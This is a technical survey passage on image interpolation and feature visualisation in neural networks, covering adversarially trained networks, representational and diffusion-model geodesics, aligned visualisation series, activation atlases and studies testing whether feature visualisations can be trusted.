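They used ε = 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image of 150,528 values, this changes each value by about two grey levels out of 255.

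With the adversarially trained network, the images between the two photographs looked plausible and had no overlaid contours, while those from the ordinary network looked much like pixel blends.

This training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell from 98.0 to 92.4 per cent on Restricted ImageNet, which groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, and from 76.1 to 57.9 per cent on the full ImageNet. The network trained this way gives better intermediate images, but they are not evidence about what the ordinary network has learned.

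Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained similar results with a form of adversarial training that searches for the harmful change with one gradient step instead of seven. This cut the training time to about a third. The transitions were again smoother than in an ordinary network. This is only a partial replication, because Engstrom and colleagues had trained the seven-step network it used for Restricted ImageNet.

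### How much comes from the starting image

Engstrom and colleagues started the searches for the ordinary network from the pixel blend. This would explain why the results resemble pixel blends, if the optimiser could match the target without changing the image much.

A ResNet-50 representation has only 2,048 numbers, so most directions in image space barely affect the match, as in the search for blind spots, and the optimiser hardly moves along them. How far it moves in the remaining directions depends on how sensitive the network is. Raising an output by 1 takes an input change of 0.01 if the slope is 100, but a change of 1 if the slope is 1. An ordinary network is so sensitive that invisible changes to the image are enough to reach the target.

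Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of unrelated photographs. They changed one photograph until its representation in the network nearly matched the other's. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the original, but with an adversarially trained network, it came to resemble the other photograph.

Low sensitivity explains why the change has to be large, but not why it looks like the target. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move, the adversarially trained network's representation stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than 3, the size of the changes it was trained against. The training therefore does not simply force the optimiser to move slightly farther than 3. Some features of the target appeared even under tight limits.

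They also started from several photographs and from random noise. With the adversarially trained network, the results resembled the target each time, even for objects from classes absent from the training data. With the ordinary network, starting from noise did not produce a recognisable image.

These checks make it unlikely that the starting image accounts for the good intermediate images. But their targets were the representations of real photographs. For a blend, there may be no image that matches exactly and many that come equally close, as in the example with units A and B. Running several searches for the same blend, starting from noise and from unrelated photographs, would show how much the intermediate images vary.

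The starting point also matters for representational geodesics. Hénaff and Simoncelli begin with the pixel blend and later minimise the pixel energy, and both steps favour double exposures. If the result still shows a clean shift, as it did with L2 pooling, the shift must come from the representation. A double exposure is harder to interpret, because the optimiser may have stopped too close to its starting point.

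If the double exposure has a lower energy than the true shift, the true shift is not the shortest path, whether or not the optimiser found the best sequence. Hénaff and Simoncelli published a related comparison for L2 pooling. The synthesised sequence stayed closest to the straight line in the representation, the true shift was nearly as close, and the pixel blend was much farther away. The same measurement for max pooling would be more useful here.

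The software library plenoptic includes the method and lets users choose a different starting sequence. According to its documentation page, *Representational Geodesic*, the method is still under construction and may not find the most informative geodesic.

### When a straight line between activations is wrong

Blending representations assumes that the layer has flattened whatever varies between the two endpoints, which can be badly wrong. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) examines a network for Mountain Car, a control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The network's activations lie along a loop, so a straight line between two of them cuts across the loop.

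Over all 1,225 pairs of 50 points, distance along the loop correlated at 0.996 with distance along the matching curve of the network's outputs. Straight-line distance in the activations correlated at only 0.06. Part of this difference comes from how the distances are measured, because distances along two matching curves tend to grow together. But the low correlation for straight-line distance shows that it is a poor guide to how the network's behaviour changes.

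### Combining a generator with an adversarially trained network

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, combine shortest paths with adversarially trained features. They also restrict every image to the output of StyleGAN, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic picture g(z). Between two fixed codes, they minimise

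E = ½ Σ_i Σ_k (w_k/δt)·‖h_k(g(z_{i+1})) − h_k(g(z_i))‖²

where h_k is the k-th chosen layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, w_k compensates for the layer's size and δt is one divided by the number of steps. Apart from the weights and the generator, this is the energy that Hénaff and Simoncelli minimised.

With the same StyleGAN2 generator, they compared four ways of choosing the path:

| Path between the endpoint images | Result |
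|---|---|
| Straight line in latent codes | warped shapes, unclear class |
| Shortest in pixels | incoherent mixtures of features |
| Shortest in an ordinary ResNet-50 | better, but with fading and sudden changes of class |
| Shortest in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 | smooth and consistent |

The generator was the same for all four, so it cannot explain the differences between them. But it helps make all the images realistic, so their realism does not reflect the classifier's features alone. The comparison also relies on visual judgement of example sequences.

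Zaher and colleagues use these paths to explain a classifier's decisions. They start with a path from one image to another, such as from a cat to a dog, then move the dog end towards the cat while keeping the classifier's answer "dog". The resulting image is meant to show the smallest meaningful change that alters the answer. For animal pictures, its average distance from the original was 0.31 when measured with a different adversarially trained network, compared with 1.75 for the best rival method. When measured with an ordinary network, the gap was much smaller, at 0.53 compared with 0.65. The larger gap probably overstates the advantage, because the method minimises the same type of distance that was used to evaluate it.

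### Shortest paths in diffusion models

A diffusion model offers other ways to measure a path. Yu and colleagues, whose paths favour probable images, define the length of a path γ as

∫ ‖γ′(t)‖ / p(γ(t)) dt

where p is the probability density in Stable Diffusion's 16,384-dimensional space.

They asked whether real movement follows such paths, using 40 computer-generated videos of simple objects in which one thing changed at a time, such as the position of a red cube or the direction of the light. Many of the videos followed paths that were approximately geodesics, and artificially bending or smoothing those paths made them less like geodesics. This supports the idea that simple movements follow short paths in a learned space, but the videos were much simpler than the film scene that Hénaff and Simoncelli used.

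For pairs of photographs, the search starts from an arc of a great circle, the shortest route over the surface of a sphere, because noisy images in this space nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre. Yu and colleagues published scores for this starting path as well as for the optimised one. These are the figures for pairs of animals and pairs of human faces:

| Measure | Starting arc | After optimisation |
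|---|---|---|
| Difference from the endpoint images (FID, lower is better) | 24.7 | 33.9 |
| Perceptual length of the sequence (lower is better) | 0.874 | 0.960 |
| Unevenness of the steps (lower is better) | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Image quality (higher is better) | 0.584 | 0.607 |

The scores changed in the same directions on their two other sets of images. Optimisation made the steps more even and the images slightly better, but it made the sequence less direct and less like the endpoint images. Much of what makes these sequences look good was therefore present before the search for a geodesic. Yu and colleagues caution that FID is unreliable for such small sets of images. They also suspect that the optimiser gets stuck near the starting arc when the two photographs differ by a large camera movement.

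Another drawback of seeking out probable images is that, in many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical sample. In a standard normal distribution with 16,384 dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, where it is about e⁸¹⁹² times as high as at a typical sample, yet nearly all samples lie about 128 units away. Yu and colleagues avoid the centre by moving every point back onto the sphere after each step, but images on the sphere can still differ greatly in probability.

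Moreau, Ferre and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Diffusion Models with the String Method*, show what this means for photographs. They carry a whole chain of 50 to 70 images through the denoising process together, restoring equal spacing after each step, and compare three versions on ImageNet:

- With denoising alone, the images look realistic, but the path depends entirely on the curve of noise from which it started.
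- With a strong push towards higher probability, the path passes through simplified, cartoon-like images that the model rates as far more probable than real photographs.
- With random noise added to that push, the chain approaches a principal curve, on which each point is the average of the samples closest to it. These images are less probable but look realistic again.

The smoothest or most probable path is therefore not necessarily the one that passes through typical images.

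Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, avoid probability and measure how much the score function s changes along the path:

E ∝ Σ_n ‖s(x_n) − s(x_{n−1})‖²

This is Hénaff and Simoncelli's energy with the diffusion model's score as the representation. If the data spread along a horizontal line with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, the score at (a, b) is (−a/1.01, −b/0.01). A step along the line changes the score by about 0.99 times the step's length, while a step directly away from the line changes it by 100 times the length. The shortest path therefore runs parallel to the data and does not bend towards their most probable point. In tests on images and video frames, Saito and Matsubara report more natural transitions than existing methods gave.

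*Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) uses the denoising network's hidden activations, instead of its score, to change the style of images. According to the paper, solving the exact geodesic equation would require derivatives of the network's Jacobian, which is impractical for a network of this size. Minimising the energy of a finite sequence needs only ordinary gradients.

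All these paths also depend on the noise level used to compute them. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports poor results for paths computed directly between clean images, where the score function changes erratically, probably because the model has memorised individual training examples. The remedy is to add noise to both endpoint images, find the path between the noisy versions and then denoise every image along it, so denoising also affects the final sequence.

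## Feature visualisations aligned between two channels

In 2017, Olah and colleagues made series of feature visualisations by shifting the objective step by step from one channel to another, so these series have no endpoint images. A year later, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah explained in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* how to keep the layout steady from frame to frame, and published a notebook that anyone can run.

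### From one objective to another

The notebook uses two channels from mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Each frame maximises the weighted sum described earlier, (1−w)·a₁ + w·a₂, where a₁ is the activation of channel 476 and a₂ that of channel 460. A series of five frames uses w values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

A channel's activation here is its average over every position in the picture. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for a related library, explains that this objective fills the picture with copies of the same pattern. The position of the copies has little effect on the average, so separately optimised frames differ more in layout than in what the weights change. In the notebook, five frames optimised for exactly the same objective, channel 460 alone, still differ, although the stronger starting noise used for this demonstration may exaggerate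 the variation.

### A part common to all frames

The remedy is a shared parameterisation, which describes frame i as

P_i = σ(U_i + S)

where U_i belongs to that frame alone and S is the same for every frame. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts S and all the U_i together. S usually has a lower resolution, so it can describe broad patches of colour and brightness but not fine detail.

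These are the notebook's settings for the aligned series:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layer | mixed4a, before its ReLU |
| Channels | 476 and 460 |
| Frames | six, each 128 by 128 pixels |
| Own part of each frame | 128 pixels wide, described by spatial frequencies |
| Parts common to all frames | 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide |
| Pairs of parts, blended along the series | 16 and 8 pixels wide |
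| Alignment penalty (optional) | weight 0.1, at layers mixed3b and mixed4a |

The code enlarges the smaller parts to 128 pixels and adds them up. The last two kinds of part differ slightly from S. They are pairs of coarse pictures, and the code gives each frame a blend of the two pictures that depends on the frame's place in the series. The coarse layout can therefore change gradually from the first frame to the last.

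Adding S changes the route the optimiser takes from the starting noise, and so which of the many good pictures it reaches. It does not rule out any picture, because each U_i has full resolution and could produce any frame by itself with S at zero. The best possible score for each frame also stays the same.

The gradients show how. Suppose for simplicity that S has full resolution, and let g_i be the gradient of frame i's objective with respect to U_i. A step of size ε changes U_i by ε·g_i. S affects all six frames, so it changes by ε times the sum of all six gradients. If ḡ is their average, the total change in U_i + S is

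ε·(g_i + 6ḡ) = ε·(7ḡ + (g_i − ḡ))

Without S, the change would be ε·(7ḡ + (g_i − ḡ)), so the shared part multiplies what the six gradients have in common by seven and leaves their differences unchanged. If an eye at the upper left would improve most of the frames, an eye tends to form there in all of them. With a coarse S, only coarse structure gets this boost. An optimiser such as Adam also changes the exact proportions.

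### The same effect with two numbers

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates the idea with the function

L(z) = (z² − 1)²

which has its minima at z = 1 and z = −1, with a hump between them at 0. Two numbers, x and y, stand for two frames, and the aim is to minimise L(x) + L(y). The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are aligned, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are not.

The derivative is L′(z) = 4z(z² − 1). Take the starting values x = 0.1 and y = −0.2. Then

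L′(0.1) = −0.396 and L′(−0.2) = 0.768

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so x rises and y falls. If we adjust them separately, each stays on its own side of the hump, and they end at (1, −1).

Now write x = s + u and y = s + v, and adjust s, u and v. The derivative with respect to u is L′(x), the derivative with respect to v is L′(y), and the derivative with respect to s is their sum, 0.372. With a step size of 0.05, u rises by 0.0198, v falls by 0.0384 and s falls by 0.0186. So x rises by only 0.0012, while y falls by 0.0570. The next steps are:

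| Step | x, separate | y, separate | x, shared | y, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.200 | 0.100 | −0.200 |
| 1 | 0.120 | −0.238 | 0.101 | −0.257 |
| 2 | 0.143 | −0.283 | 0.093 | −0.333 |
| 3 | 0.172 | −0.335 | 0.071 | −0.433 |
| 4 | 0.205 | −0.395 | 0.029 | −0.559 |
| 5 | 0.244 | −0.462 | −0.036 | −0.707 |
| End | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

y starts farther than x from the top of the hump, on a steeper part of the slope, so y has more influence on s. From the second step on, s falls faster than u rises, and x begins to fall. x crosses zero at the fifth step, and after that its own gradient also leads to −1.

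Near the hump, L′(z) is about −4z. With very small steps, the average of x and y grows exponentially at a rate of 12, while the difference between them grows at a rate of 4. Without the shared part, both would grow at a rate of 4. This threefold increase in the average's growth rate is the two-frame version of the sevenfold boost.

Alignment is more likely but still not certain. If the pair starts at x = 0.1 and y = −0.1, the two gradients cancel exactly in s, and the pair ends at (1, −1). It also ends there from x = 0.9 and y = −0.8, because both numbers start close to their separate minima.

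### The optional penalty

The notebook can also penalise differences between frames directly. Lucent, which includes the same function, defines the penalty as the squared distance between the activations of neighbouring frames at a chosen layer. The penalty also covers frames that aren't neighbours, with less weight the farther apart they are.

Unlike the shared part, the penalty changes the objective, so a frame can score better by resembling its neighbours as well as by increasing its own weighted sum. The notebook calls this a mostly aesthetic experiment, and Lucent's documentation suggests that the function may be obsolete because the shared part works well by itself. However, both the 2017 series and the final figure in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* used such a penalty.

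One of the penalised layers is mixed4a, which contains the two channels under study. The pictures were therefore optimised partly for gradual change in those channels' activations, which matters when interpreting them.

### What the frames show

In the notebook's aligned series, a yellow swirl near the top left of the first frames gradually becomes an eye. According to the notebook, another run may not contain this swirl, and the alignment is imperfect, though much better than before. A change is also visible in the unaligned series, whose frames are optimised separately. Its second frame keeps the abstract, painting-like pattern of channel 476 but starts to include ovals.

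The frames suggest that the two features can combine within one picture. The aligned frames also suggest which part of one pattern replaces which part of the other. In a simpler example from Olah and colleagues, adding a channel for black-and-white pictures to a channel for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

The published code prints scores that give some further evidence about channels 476 and 460. Each total sums the weighted activations of all the frames after 512 steps.

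| Series | Total score | Average per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate frames | 5,701 | 1,140 |
| Six frames, all showing one common picture | 6,464 | 1,077 |
| Six frames, all showing one common picture 8 pixels wide | 363 | 61 |
| Six frames with own and shared parts, no penalty | 7,414 | 1,236 |

The 8-pixel picture alone activates the channels very little, so almost all the activation comes from finer detail. The coarse parts can still influence where things appear in the image.

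Alignment does not seem to lower the score. The aligned series averages 8 per cent higher than the separate frames, but this is probably within the normal variation between runs. Three published runs that optimised channel 476 alone, with different versions of the software, reached activations of 1,147, 1,235 and 1,281 for that channel.

The single common picture is the most informative. Each channel's weights add up to 3 over six evenly spaced frames, so a total of 6,464 means that a₁ + a₂ was about 2,155 for this picture. Two separate pictures, one for each channel, reached 1,281 and 1,673, so the common picture reached 73 per cent of their combined 2,954.

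If the common picture had one pattern on its left half and the other on its right, each channel would respond over half the area, and their activations would sum to about 1,477. The actual sum is much higher, which suggests that the patterns overlap or share elements. But this assumes that each channel does not respond to the other's pattern. If the picture made for channel 460 alone also gave channel 476 an activation of 482, the sum would reach 2,155 without the picture combining the two patterns. The code does not print channel 476's activation on that picture.

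### Does a smooth series mean related features?

The shared part could make a swirl appear to turn into an eye even if the network doesn't relate swirls to eyes. Suppose the shared part puts a round, yellowish blob at the top left of every frame. Channel 476 might respond best if the blob contains a swirl, and channel 460 if it contains an eye. The series would then show a swirl becoming an eye, although the only link between them is the blob that the method put there.

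Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because an animation can be smooth without using the network being studied. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* includes another kind of animation, made with a small network that turns each position in a picture into a colour. Mordvintsev and colleagues trained two such networks to produce two different pictures, then blended their parameters. The pictures in between change smoothly, even though they were not optimised for any objective.

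Weighted sums also have a limitation of their own. Suppose that a channel pair allows only these four kinds of picture:

| Picture | a₁ | a₂ | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern only | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Second pattern only | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Strong mixture | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weak mixture | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

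In a series of five frames, a perfect optimiser would produce the first pattern twice, the strong mixture once and the second pattern twice. The series would change in two jumps even though a mixture exists. The weak mixture would not score highest at any weight, so its absence from a series does not mean that the two features are incompatible.

The halfway frame may not balance the two channels fairly, because channel 460 reached a higher activation than channel 476, so equal weights favour it. If we scale each channel by the activation it reached alone, the balance point is at about w = 0.43.

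Olah and colleagues caution more generally that a series shows how two directions in a layer interact, whereas hundreds interact when the network processes a photograph. The frames also move between two objectives, not two training images, so they provide little information about the inputs between two photographs.

### When only the starting image changes

An earlier experiment, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), kept the objective fixed and used blends of photographs. It studied output units of CaffeNet, which often respond to several very different kinds of picture. The "grocery store" unit, for example, responds to rows of produce and to shopfronts.

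The researchers chose two training photographs of the same class from different visual groups, such as a close-up of ostrich heads against the sky and distant ostriches on a plain. They made eight blends between the two and used every image in the series as a starting point for maximising the activation of the same class unit.

The results usually showed one kind of picture or the other, not a hybrid. The ostrich series switched from large heads to distant birds. For fishing reels, the two starting points nearest a photograph of a distant fisherman still produced a close-up of a reel. Photographs of a stuffed bell pepper and a cut one both led to whole peppers.

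So a series can change its subject when only the starting image changes, and differences between starting images can disappear from the results. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers may have a larger basin of attraction because they are more common in the training data. A change between frames in an aligned series could likewise come from the optimiser reaching a different basin rather than from the new weights.

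### Proposed controls

The notebook's few example series cannot separate these explanations. The following controls are proposals, not experiments that Mordvintsev and colleagues report:

- Make the whole series from 20 or more different starting noises, and count how often the same change appears. The people who judge the frames should not know their order or which channels produced them.
- Keep the shared part but give every frame the same objective. Any change that remains must come from the noise, from the optimiser or from the coarse pairs that blend along the series. Only a larger change in the real series would be evidence about the channels.
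- Report a₁ and a₂ separately for each frame, including the activation of each channel in the frame made for the other. This would show whether a halfway frame really excites both.
- Make aligned series between randomly chosen pairs of channels. If swirls turn into eyes or ovals just as neatly there, neatness does not indicate a special relationship.

Some later studies of feature visualisation use similar checks. *VITAL* (2025) reports pictures from three random seeds for every ImageNet category. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) made five pictures for each target in a model of brain responses. For a region selective for faces, the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Runs with identical seeds also produced different pictures because of hardware rounding, though the pictures stayed face-like. Reporting activations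 is therefore useful, but choosing the frame with the highest activation could discard the clearest picture.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) shows how to make the random comparison. It ranked channels by how much they supported a classifier's answer on photographs of birds, and visualised the top ones. In a separate test, it replaced those channels' activations with average values. In all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size, this lowered the classifier's margin for its answer more, on average, than doing the same to matched random channels. This test shows that the channels matter for the decision, but not that the visualisations describe them correctly.

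A shared part might also help compare networks. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learns a set of concepts common to several vision models and makes a picture of the same concept for each model. But each picture comes from an independent search, so some of the differences between them may again come from chance differences in layout.

### Taking the layout from a photograph

Another way to hold the layout steady is to take it from a real picture. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained a diffusion model to turn a classifier's activations, taken from every position of the last layer that still has a spatial grid, back into a natural-looking image. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken one concept in those activations, make a new image and compare it with the original.

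Accurate reconstruction depends on keeping the grid of activations. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the top prediction for the original image was among the five most probable classes for 94 per cent of the reconstructed images. This fell to 42 per cent when Neukirch and colleagues first averaged the activations over all positions.

The images look much more realistic than ordinary feature visualisations, but the diffusion model contributes some of what they show. It also samples from a range of possible images, so two reconstructions can differ even when the concept has not changed. It would be useful to apply the same-objective control here too, by making several images from unaltered activations and measuring how much they vary.

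### Averaging activations from a million photographs

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used photographs to decide which combinations of channels to visualise. An activation atlas is a map of the combinations that occur in a layer. They made it in four steps:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training photographs through GoogLeNet. For each photograph, record the activations of all channels at one random position, avoiding the edges.
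2. Use UMAP, a method for reducing dimensions, to arrange the million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make a picture for each average by feature visualisation.

The last step needs a special objective. Let v be the average and h the activations that the picture produces. The ordinary choice is to maximise the dot product h·v, but a picture can achieve a high dot product by exciting a single channel extremely strongly. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply it by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v:

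(h·v) · cosⁿ(h, v)

Suppose v = (1, 1). The activations (3, 0) have a dot product of 3 with v and a cosine of 0.71, while (1.4, 1.4) have a dot product of 2.8 and a cosine of 1. The dot product is higher for (3, 0), even though the second channel is zero. With n = 1, multiplying each dot product by its cosine gives scores of 2.1 and 2.8, so (1.4, 1.4) scores higher.

In the atlas of layer mixed4c, one area contains animal heads, another fur, and another feet on different kinds of ground. The ground changes to beaches and then to water. In the fruit area, the number of pieces grows along one path. Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the finished map and caution that they do not know how the paths run through the original space of hundreds of dimensions. Neighbouring cells also do not form an aligned series, because each has its own average and its own search.

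### A baseball and a great white shark

Each cell has a label for the class its activations most support. To estimate this support, Carter and colleagues multiplied each activation by the rate at which the class's logit rises with it, then added up the products. They compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One of the shark cells looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and it supported "baseball" most strongly. They inferred that the network uses the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

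To test a prediction based on this, they pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

Another cell, which helped distinguish scuba divers from snorkellers, looked round and metallic and supported "steam locomotive" more than any other class. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network may use a locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. They tested ten pasted patches in all, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two cases out of five, or about half with the best corner and patch size for each photograph.

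Carter and colleagues also pasted patches of random noise, to check that a patch did not work merely by covering the original object. The atlas evidence is stronger than the aligned frames because a picture led to a prediction about photographs that often held, but it does not prove that teeth and stitching excite exactly the same detector. Carter and colleagues also note that they tested only one network, that many comparisons between classes yield no such patch, and that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably.

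### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can show only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs. Carter and colleagues suspect that the uniform skin colour of people in their atlas reflects the training data. An atlas made from photographs without sea animals could lack the area that led to the shark test, even if the network had the relevant detector. More photographs of the same kind would not help much, since 100,000 activations were often enough for a good atlas.

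Averaging can also hide things, because the average of two different kinds of activation may not correspond to any photograph, as with the toy units A and B. Smaller cells make such mixtures less likely but make the map harder to survey. UMAP's settings also affect the map, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, which makes layers or networks hard to compare.

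The atlas also does not show how a combination breaks down into its parts, because each cell averages hundreds of channels. An aligned series changes the weights of two known channels. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) proposes something in between, an atlas for a single feature. This atlas arranges about 10,000 images by how the previous activations contribute to that feature, and colours them by how strongly the feature responds. It shows what suppresses the feature as well as what excites it.

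### Highlighting what two photographs have in common

In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) compare two real images rather than generating a new one. They recorded from parts of the macaque visual cortex that respond more to bodies than to objects, to find out why some objects still excite these cells. Each "neuron" in the study is a recording site that picks up several nearby cells.

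They modelled each site with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The predicted response is the weighted sum Σ_k w_k·a_k, where a_k is the activation of feature k in a late layer. They fitted the weights using only images of a computer-generated monkey in different poses. The predictions still correlated significantly with the recorded responses to objects at about 94 per cent of sites in one region and 95 per cent in the other, so bodies and objects seem to excite these cells partly through the same features.

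To explain the response to an object, the method finds a body image with similar relevant features. If a_k and b_k are the activations for the object and the body, feature k contributes

β_k = (w_k·a_k)(w_k·b_k) / (‖w⊙a‖·‖w⊙b‖)

to their similarity, where w⊙a is the list of products w_k·a_k. The similarity is the sum of all the β_k. For example, let the activations be (3, 4, 0) for the object and (3, 0, 4) for the body. If all three weights are 1, only the first feature contributes, and the similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. If the second and third weights are 0, the similarity is 1, because the images differ only in features that do not affect this site.

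For each feature, the method then calculates which pixels would change its activation most, smooths this map and scales it to length 1. For each image, it adds up the maps, weighted by β_k. If all activations are zero or positive, the strength of the final map cannot exceed the similarity. Two images with little in common therefore produce faint maps, which makes a failed match easy to recognise.

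The highlighted parts often resembled each other. Long parts of objects matched arms and shoulders, and other parts matched tails, heads or torsos. Some stubby objects matched crouching monkeys. The maps stayed faint for some objects that strongly excited a site, either because the site responded to something absent from the monkey images or because the model had missed a feature.

The examples come from sites where the model predicted responses to objects well, and from the most similar pairs among the top images, so they show the method at its best. The formula multiplies by w_k twice, which removes the sign of the weight. A shared feature that lowers the predicted response therefore gets the same positive β_k as one that raises it, and the map may highlight features that lower the response it is meant to explain. Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the highlighted fragments to the monkeys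 during recording, which would test directly whether those parts of an object are enough to excite the cells.

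## Tests of whether feature visualisations can be trusted

People usually want a feature visualisation to explain what a part of a network responds to in ordinary photographs, not just in images made to excite it. An aligned series is meant to do the same for two channels at once. To test whether the images explain responses to ordinary photographs, researchers have measured activations inside networks and asked people to predict a network's responses.

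### Following an image through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, reasoned that if a picture made for the "cat" unit explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They tested this on the class units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, where the correct meaning of each unit is known.

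They compared pairs of images with Spearman's rank correlation, which orders a layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image and measures how well the two orders agree. Suppose a photograph produces the activations 0, 2, 5 and 9 in four units, and a visualisation produces 1, 30, 80 and 400. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. Stronger activations from a visualisation therefore don't by themselves lower the correlation.

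Even unrelated photographs have something in common, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the correlations:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means that visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that visualisations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

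The test covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each, and 138 layers and sublayers. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a pizza as to those for a "cat" visualisation. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

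Low scores matter least in the earliest layers, because a helpful visualisation could have different edges and colours from a photograph. They matter more in the middle layers, some of which Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. The rise near the end is weak evidence that visualisations and photographs take the same route through the network, because the optimiser directly raises the final unit's activation, which would likely produce some agreement in the layers just before it.

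An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the visualisations' low scores. Visualisations differ from the training photographs, which could have lowered their scores, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same kind of object still produced much more similar activations than visualisations did, except in the last few layers.

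Differences in layout may explain part of the low correlation. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, and the correlation compares them position by position. Photographs often have one object near the middle, while a visualisation may fill the frame with copies of a pattern, so the correlation could be low even if both images excite the same channels. Averaging each channel over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much layout matters.

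Even a high score would not show that a visualisation can be trusted. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. They also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

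### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also considered what we could learn from a visualisation if the optimiser worked perfectly. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for image x, and suppose we know which images give the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. They asked how well we could then predict f(x) for a new image.

Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, they prove that no method of reading the visualisations can guarantee anything better. Two small ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 show why:

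f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f is 0 and g is 1. Anyone who knows only these extremes must predict the same value at x = 0.5 for both functions, and that prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

Knowing more about the function in advance helps surprisingly little:

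| Known in advance | Close prediction guaranteed? | Can one tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that f is a neural network | no | no |
| f is made of affine pieces | no | no |
| f never falls, or never rises | no | no |
| f is convex | no | no |
| f has a known limit on its slope | no | only if the limit is small |
| f is affine, with several inputs | no | no |
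| f is affine, with one input | yes | yes |
| f is constant | yes | yes |

Feature visualisation fails even for simple affine functions because pixel values have limits. The best image sets every pixel to its highest or lowest value, which shows the sign of each weight but not its size. For example, if pixels a and b range from 0 to 1, then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b) and 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b) are both highest at a = 1, b = 0 and lowest at a = 0, b = 1, but at a = 1, b = 1 the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1.

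These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that feature visualisations can be trusted. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often visualisations mislead in networks trained on photographs. The argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, so it gives no reason to prefer those to synthetic images.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units, using scores from an earlier study of how well people could interpret them. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimisation were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's scores. The evidence is preliminary, because a measure of how straight the whole optimisation path was had practically no correlation with the scores.

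### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much visualisations help people predict which images excite a channel. Each participant saw reference images for a GoogLeNet channel, which were either synthetic or photographs. They also saw two new photographs, one that excited the channel strongly and one that excited it weakly, and had to pick the one that excited it strongly.

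| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| A single synthetic image | 65% |
| A single photograph | 73% |

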